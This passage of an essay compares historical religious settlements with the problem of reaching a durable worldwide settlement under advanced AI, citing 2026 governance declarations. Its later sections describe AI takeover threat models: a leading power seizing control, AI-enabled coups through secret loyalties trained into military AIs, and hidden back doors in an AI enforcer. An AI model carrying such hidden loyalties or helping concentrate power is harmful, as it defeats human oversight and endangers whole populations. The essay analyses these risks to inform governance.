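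The ratio came from a 1932 census in which Christians were slightly more than half the population. Lebanon has never held another official census. Muslims had more children and fewer of them emigrated, so by the 1970s most observers believed they were the majority. Parliament then had 54 Christians and 45 Muslims. If Muslims had been 60 per cent of the population, proportional representation would have given them 59 seats.

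Christian leaders had reason to resist even modest reform, because a stronger Muslim majority in parliament could have demanded more. Without a census, each side could believe the population figures that suited it. Civil war began in 1975 and lasted fifteen years, killing well over 100,000 people.

Some historians blame Lebanon's civil war on the rigidity of the National Pact, while others blame Lebanon's neighbours. Thousands of Palestinian fighters moved to Lebanon after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971, and Syria and Israel later sent in armies. The Lebanese publisher Ghassan Tueni called it a war fought for others. Many Shia were also poor and had grievances that a new ratio of Christian to Muslim seats in parliament would not have removed.

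These explanations seem to fit together under Fearon's model. The population changed over decades, slowly enough for the two sides to renegotiate their shares along the way. The arrival of Palestinian fighters, who were well armed and allied with one side, changed the military balance within a few years. On this reading, the pact's rigidity left a large gap between political and actual power, and the fighters' arrival made that gap suddenly dangerous.

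Westphalia was just as rigid, since it tied people's rights to conditions in a single year for a century and a half. But it mainly fixed things each community could have separately, such as churches, schools and land, and it prevented either religion from outvoting the other. Lebanon's pact fixed shares in a central government that controlled the army and the budget for everyone, so a group that lost its share could lose everything else afterwards.

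The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped to end Lebanon's civil war, gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament and reduced the president's powers. An equal split does not depend on a census, so neither side can gain seats by growing. Lebanon has not had another civil war on that scale, but the need for its religious groups to agree has often paralysed its politics, and it has twice gone more than two years without a president.

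### The millets: self-government without equality

The Ottoman Empire ruled much of south-eastern Europe and the Middle East for several centuries. Its Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish communities, known as millets, ran their own schools and their own courts for marriage, divorce and inheritance. Their leaders often helped collect taxes and answered to the sultan for their members' behaviour.

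The communities were not equal. Non-Muslim men paid an extra tax, Islamic courts gave less weight to their testimony against Muslims, and Christians needed permission to build a church. Christians could convert to Islam, but Muslims who converted to Christianity could face execution. Members also had little protection from their own clergy, who could punish dissent. The philosopher Will Kymlicka describes the system as tolerance between groups without freedom of conscience for individuals.

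Under this arrangement, the sultan could withdraw a community's privileges, and its members had little power to stop him. He had reasons not to, because separate communities paid taxes and kept order at little cost to him. This could keep the peace for a long time, but every minority depended on the ruler remaining strong and willing to protect it.

In the nineteenth century the Ottoman Empire weakened, and its rulers promised legal equality, hoping to keep their subjects loyal. Some Muslims resented the loss of their higher status, while Greeks, Serbs and others had begun fighting for their own states. European powers claimed the right to protect Ottoman Christians, so officials increasingly saw them as allies of the enemy. During the First World War the government organised the genocide of the Armenians. In 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to a compulsory exchange of more than a million people,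 with religion determining who had to move.

The millets may never have been a single system. In 1982 the historian Benjamin Braude argued that later writers had described varied local arrangements as if they were the uniform institution of the nineteenth century. If he is right, describing the millets as one settlement that lasted four hundred years is misleading. They would be evidence that many small bargains, which officials could change one at a time, can outlast one grand agreement.

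### What the lasting settlements had in common

The cases differ in what a group could gain by growing stronger and in who could act against a breach:

| Settlement | What a growing group could gain | Who could act against a breach | Time before it collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augsburg | A new territory whenever a ruler converted, except the bishops' lands | Mainly the emperor, who belonged to one side | 63 years |
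| Westphalia | Very little that the 1624 date protected | The emperor, rulers of all three faiths, France and Sweden | About 155 years |
| Lebanon's pact | Control of the state, if it could force a change in the ratio | Nobody both sides trusted | 32 years |
| Millets | Independence, once the empire weakened | The sultan | Up to four centuries, in varying forms |

A settlement seems more likely to last if it includes every group strong enough to wreck it, and if a side that grows stronger still can't take what the other most needs. Rules can prevent this by fixing rights as they stood on a past date, or by requiring both sides to agree to any change. But such rules are safer for churches and schools than for control of an army, and they protect people only if someone is able and willing to enforce them.

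France is another test of enforcement. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants the right to worship in many places and let them keep fortified towns. The king ended this military protection in 1629 after defeating a Protestant revolt. Protestants kept their rights for more than fifty years afterward, but only because successive governments chose to respect them. In 1685 Louis XIV cancelled the edict, and perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled the country.

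This is weak evidence for general rules. Of the four main cases, two lasted for more than a century and two did not. Suppose a historian checked them for twenty irrelevant features, each as likely to be present as absent. Each feature would have a one in eight chance of perfectly dividing the lasting cases from the others, so two or three would probably do so by luck. The theory of commitment problems gives some reason to take the features listed here more seriously than random ones, but people who already know how the cases ended can easily find the pattern they expect.

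The cases are also weak evidence about whether a settlement could last thousands of years. A settlement with a 1 in 500 chance of collapsing each year would have a 73 per cent chance of lasting 155 years, as Westphalia did, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting five thousand. We can't tell from Westphalia alone whether the yearly risk was that high or far lower.

A worldwide settlement would also differ from all of these in having no outsiders. No outside conqueror like Napoleon could destroy it, and no neighbour could arm one side against another. But no outside power like France or Sweden could help a wronged member either, so communities would have to enforce the rules on one another or build machines to do it for them.

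## How a mixed world could reach a settlement, and how it could fail

Rival societies would have to agree on the terms of a worldwide settlement before they could enforce it on one another. Advanced AI could upset the balance of power between governments within a few years. By late 2026 many governments had signed statements about it, but these contain few firm rules, and the two strongest powers have not signed them.

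### What governments have agreed so far

The parties to any settlement would start with very unequal power. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that two countries and a few companies had the capacity to turn AI into weapons. He presumably meant the United States and China. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he also warned that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people.

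Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as its first signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The day after the meeting, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had stayed out, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone soon joined, and by the Barbados summit Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

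The companies promised to build ways to shut down their own models and to support outside tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no common limit on what anyone may build. The text changed slightly after the ceremony. Canada's version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification to that list.

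The United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. After a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In November, Bessent said that a new dialogue on AI had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

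All this falls well short of the four common rules that rival cultures would probably need to survive together:

| Common rule | Nearest equivalent for AI in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No war between members | US and Chinese plans for better military crisis communications | Anything to stop a deliberate attack |
| Limits on the most dangerous technologies | Companies' promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | A limit that binds every country |
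| Inspection | Outside tests of some companies' models | Access to companies and states that have not signed |
| A way to settle disputes | The US–China incident channel | Anyone with authority to decide who is right |

Guterres asked UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold members to the deadline. Macron suggested letting companies into a market only if they accept the Paris principles, a form of enforcement that needs no army. This could work on a company that wants French customers, but it would do little to restrain a government that builds AI for its own army.

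Companies also disagree about how much to restrain AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

### From blind forces to deliberate steering

Declarations like these are early attempts to choose where the world goes. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) ask what would happen if such attempts began to succeed.

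They divide history according to what best explains it. Ten billion years ago that was physics, ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago it was the spread of ideas. Each gave rise to the next without any foresight. People can plan ahead, but so far they do it well only for projects such as a building or a vaccination campaign. Markets, arms races and inherited laws still have more influence on the distant future than anyone's plans for it.

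The choice transition is the process by which deliberate steering would become strong enough to control which new forces emerge. Whoever did the steering would need to foresee how such forces arise, care about the distant future and act together. Biological evolution has no foresight, so it could not stop culture from overtaking it. A group that saw a rival force coming could block it, so the group's influence might never end.

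In a world of many cultures, a settlement could become permanent at this point. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas stress that this does not require a single chooser. Many factions could keep their own aims and make most decisions separately, as long as they could foresee dangers such as an arms race and avoid them together. They would not have to solve every coordination problem among themselves. A singleton might solve those problems but have no interest in the distant future.

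AI could bring about the transition by improving coordination. Two governments could each give secret information to an AI negotiator, let it work out a fair bargain, and then delete the negotiator so the secrets don't leak. An AI inspector could search a laboratory and report only whether its owners were keeping to a treaty. Rivals could jointly build an AI to carry out their agreement, which would ease the commitment problem because neither side would have to rely on the other's promise.

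The transition could also come through concentrated power. If machines do most of the work, elites need less cooperation from workers and have less reason to share power with them. The leading AI project might pull far ahead, and its owners could use AI to run a huge territory without relying on deputies they didn't fully trust. Voters might even choose to give a democratic government much more power if AI made it better at respecting their wishes.

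A settlement is probably easier to reach if power is concentrated, since many separate powers would have to agree on a direction and predict how they would affect one another. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition can reach a settlement before any single actor can seize control. They think this is probably not feasible today but might become so later. That depends on whether AI improves negotiation before it makes a takeover possible. Developers have some influence over the order because they choose which abilities to work on first.

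Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think some choice transition is very likely eventually. Elias Schmied, a reader of the essay, replied that they understate the difficulty. Most of the earlier forces were forms of competition, so permanent steering would have to control every kind of competition, even among the ideas of the people doing the steering. Learning seems to involve trying variations and keeping what works, so selection could return through it. Schmied's objection is strongest against a group that wants to plan everything. A coalition that only wanted to rule out conquest and a few other disasters could leave most competition alone.

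### Could machines keep an agreement for a million years?

Even a coalition with modest aims would need its agreement to last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make institutions far more durable than any in history. Past institutions changed when their founders died, when successors reinterpreted the founders' words, or when soldiers and officials switched sides. If people could build AI that matched human abilities and faithfully pursued a given goal, they could guard against all of these:

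1. They could store the agreement digitally, in many copies, and use the intact copies to repair any damaged ones.
2. They could save an AI that understood what the founders meant and restart it from the same saved state whenever a new question arose, so that its values never drifted.
3. They could have other AIs carry out its rulings and check one another for changes.
4. They could give the institution enough military power to defeat any challenger.

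Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The first step is the most secure. Suppose each copy of the agreement has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage each year, and caretakers repair all the copies at the end of the year as long as most are intact. The chance of losing the true text within five thousand years is then about 77 per cent with three copies and about 1 in 450,000 with eleven.

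Extra copies of the text don't protect it against a flaw they all share. If there were a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of discovering a trick that corrupted every copy at once, the text would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting five thousand years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million. Rival cultures could reduce this risk by each building its own AI and requiring most of the AIs to agree before the institution used force. But models from different companies often give similar answers, so the cultures' AIs might make the same mistakes.

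Interpreting a treaty is harder than storing it. A treaty signed in 2040 might ban "weapons", and two thousand years later someone might ask whether the ban covers a way of changing people's moods from a distance. A mind saved in 2040 would need a long briefing to understand the question, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the answer. An AI that had been running for those two thousand years would understand the question better, but its values might have changed.

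Rivals would also have to believe that nobody had hidden a back door in the enforcer. One programming contest was won by code that would secretly help a state cheat on nuclear disarmament, which suggests how hard it is to check for back doors. A short list of duties, such as repelling invasions and protecting people who want to leave, would give the enforcer less to misinterpret and its inspectors less to examine. Who controls the enforcer first matters a great deal, because it could preserve a tyranny as effectively as a treaty.

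### One society uses its lead to take over

A modest lead in AI could become decisive if AI sped up its own development. If capabilities double every year, a country that stays six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead will make the country 64 times as capable after six months at the new pace.

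The rival can foresee this, and may prefer sabotage or war now to relying on the goodwill of a country it will soon be unable to resist. The leader may in turn expect sabotage and seize the rival's laboratories to prevent it. Two societies that would have been content with their own territory could end up fighting over the whole world.

A takeover could also start inside the leading country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how someone who controlled the training of military or government AIs could give them a secret loyalty. That person would then need very few human supporters.

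One early sign would be a company or government becoming more secretive as its lead grows. It might stop reporting incidents, keep its best models for its own use and turn away outside testers just as progress accelerates. It might only be protecting trade secrets, but its rivals would have no way to tell.

The best time to agree on a settlement is before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two powers are equally likely to win everything in a race, and each values half the world's resources at 90 per cent of the whole. Each should then prefer an equal split to a race, which is worth only 50 per cent of the whole on average. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning should still prefer to share, but one with a 95 per cent chance should not, so the opportunity to share disappears once the lead is large enough. It may never exist for a power that values every additional galaxy equally, however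 many it already has.

An agreement to share would also need checks inside each country. Outside experts could examine military AIs for hidden loyalties, and developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders. How much this training helped would depend on who could change the law.

### Rivals fix the terms too early

The fear of a takeover gives rivals a reason to settle everything quickly, but a quick settlement would reflect the interests of those who negotiated it. Most of the world has barely joined the discussion of AI. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on governing AI in July 2026 had never taken part in one before. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. When asked, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency.

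Future generations have even less influence, and no delegation can truly speak for them. *The Choice Transition* quotes C. S. Lewis's warning that if one age gains full power over its descendants, "all men who live after it are the patients of that power".

The US Constitution shows how a settlement can go wrong. As written in 1787, it barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved people before 1808 and prohibited any amendment to that clause until then. The people harmed most had no say. But the clause expired in 1808, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. A machine that enforced the same clause without an end date might have protected the trade forever.

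AIs might be the largest group that a settlement leaves out. Nobody knows whether any AI has experiences or interests that matter morally. If some do, a permanent settlement that treats them as property could be a catastrophe. But giving them equal votes could let whoever copies them fastest win every election. In a country of ten million people, one million AI voters that doubled their numbers every month would be a majority within four months.

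Richard Ngo, speaking at the same July 2025 workshop as Carlsmith, suggested that beings of very unequal power could have healthy relations like those between parents and children. The comparison offers some hope for both humans and AIs, but it leaves out that parents are safe because they usually love their children before they have any power over them, and because the children eventually grow up.

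Negotiators should be most suspicious of a clause when none of them can explain how a later generation could change it. But they can't leave every clause open, because the strongest party could then rewrite whatever it disliked. The Peace of Westphalia lasted partly because members of a growing faith could not reopen the question of who owned which church.

A settlement would work better if it treated rules that restrain power differently from rules about who deserves protection. It could make a ban on conquest almost impossible to repeal, and make protection against cruelty easy to extend to new groups but very hard to take away. Extending the vote is more dangerous than extending protection because new voters could change all the other rules, so AIs might receive protection long before they could vote.

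### Cultures survive in name only

A settlement could also fail without anyone breaking it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI replaces the people, that reason disappears:

| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
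|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers and customers | Machines do the work, and firms sell more and more to other automated firms |
| State | Rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI companies pay most of the taxes, and machines replace soldiers and officials |
| Culture | Ideas spread only if people adopt and repeat them | AIs write, select and discuss most of what spreads |

Some oil states already show part of this pattern, because a government funded by oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers' consent. The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that paid most of the taxes would have more influence over the law, and the media they owned could persuade people that this was normal. All of this could happen without an AI rebelling or a dictator seizing power, so there may never be a single moment when people realise they have to resist.

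Under these conditions, the farming villages in the opening example might keep their festivals and religious law for a thousand years. Machines would grow their food, an AI would write their sermons and judge their quarrels, and an automated government would decide how much land they could keep. The villagers would still live differently from the monks and the traders, so a survey that counted cultures would not detect a problem, even though no important decision would depend on what any of them wanted.

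The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that this would happen if people could cheaply build AIs that did what their users intended. People could then ask their AIs whether they were losing control and how to prevent it. This is a strong reply for people who still have power when they ask. But if they have already lost it, even a good AI may only be able to explain why others can ignore them.

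Ownership could matter more than advice. People who owned their land and a share of the machines could stay rich and influential without working. But they would depend on the state to protect their property, and an automated state might have little need of them. The risk therefore seems greatest where people lose their economic value before they secure either ownership or lasting political rights.

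A good test of whether a state still depends on its citizens is what happens when they refuse to cooperate. If a general strike stops nothing and a tax revolt costs the government almost nothing, the state no longer depends on them, even if elections continue. It is harder to see whether a culture still depends on people. Tianyi Qiu, another speaker at the July 2025 workshop, presented evidence of feedback loops in which AI output influences what people produce and can entrench particular beliefs or values.

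Each community could hold a share of the world's automated wealth, train its own AIs and reserve certain decisions for people. Aviv Ovadya, at the same workshop, considered adding AI delegates to democratic institutions, which might help citizens keep up with automated officials. All these safeguards have drawbacks. For example, a community whose human judges take a week over each case may lose business to one whose machines take a second. A common rule could reserve the same decisions for people everywhere, but cultures that trusted machines more than human judges would object.

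### Talks stall until there is a disaster

Rivals who avoid the other three failures may still never sign a treaty. A simple bargaining model shows why even sensible leaders might wait too long. Two powers both want a treaty, but each prefers its own terms. The side that gives in gets 45 points, and the other gets 55. Each year without a treaty carries a 2 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

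A side that holds out for another year loses about 0.9 points on average (2 per cent of 45), but gains 10 if the other side gives in. The expected loss and gain are equal when each side has a 9 per cent chance per year of giving in. The stand-off then lasts about five years on average and has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Lowering the yearly risk does not change the one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, because each side then has reason to hold out longer. If the risk falls to 1 per cent a year, that means about twice as long. Reducing the difference between winning and losing does help. With terms of 49 and 51, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2 per cent, and with terms of 35 and 65 it rises to 30 per cent. This is a good reason to negotiate in small steps and avoid one grand bargain that decides who will own the stars.

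The model probably overstates how wisely leaders would act. It assumes that both sides know how large the danger is, that neither expects to grow stronger by waiting, and that neither uses the shared danger as a threat. If the United States and China each expect to be ahead in AI next year, each has a further reason to delay a settlement.

Talks are stalling if each summit repeats the last one's promises without adding a limit specific enough to be broken. Guterres's deadline of November 2027 for a framework with independent oversight will be an early test.

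A near-disaster can end a stalemate. In 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within ten months, they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. They moved so quickly partly because they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. Governments could likewise draft an AI treaty now, even if they are not yet willing to sign it.

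A trigger that does not depend on a disaster would be safer. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an institution with the power to convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. A meeting would not guarantee a decision, and neither the United States nor China was among the signatories. But states that had already agreed on the thresholds would find it harder to argue that it was too soon to talk.

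### The search for a positive plan

Researchers have started to look for futures that avoid all of these failures. The Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop, held on 14 July 2025, drew people from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. It included a debate over whether decent societies can survive competition, and speakers also proposed remedies for particular problems. Jacob Steinhardt suggested publishing many examples of AIs acting on good values for future models to learn from, much as children learn from moral fables. Ryan Lowe argued that making AI safe also means reforming the institutions that develop and use it.

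These proposals did not amount to a plan. David Duvenaud, one of the organisers, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that "no one has yet proposed, in my mind, any especially plausible trajectory" in which advanced AI arrives and the world still respects human interests. The best plan he could see was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. He also worried that the workshop would make people think experts had the problem under control.

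Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so he had reasons for pessimism before the workshop began. Most of the talks also lasted less than ten minutes. Forethought's proposal for a series of short-lived constitutions is at least an outline of a plan, but it begins with a leading country inviting everyone else to share power and does not explain why it would. A convincing plan would have to show why each powerful group would take the next step, given what the others were likely to do.

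Duvenaud wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He thought that experts speculate too little, and that pressing them would have shown outsiders how undeveloped thinking in this area is. The next workshop, in San Diego in December 2025, turned to culture, economics and governance, and Millidge gave his talk on competition and values there. His six conditions for cooperation come closer to what Duvenaud wanted because people can check whether real AIs meet them, but the list does not show how to bring them about.

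Beatrice Erkers had offered two more hopeful scenarios in July. In one, countries coordinate to limit AIs that act on their own and keep AI mainly as a tool. In the other, many groups develop technology separately and emphasise defence, so that no one group can dominate. The first would leave people in charge of their institutions, but the United States and China would both have to accept the limit and be able to verify it. The second needs no such agreement, but the defences would have to reach weaker societies before the weapons did.
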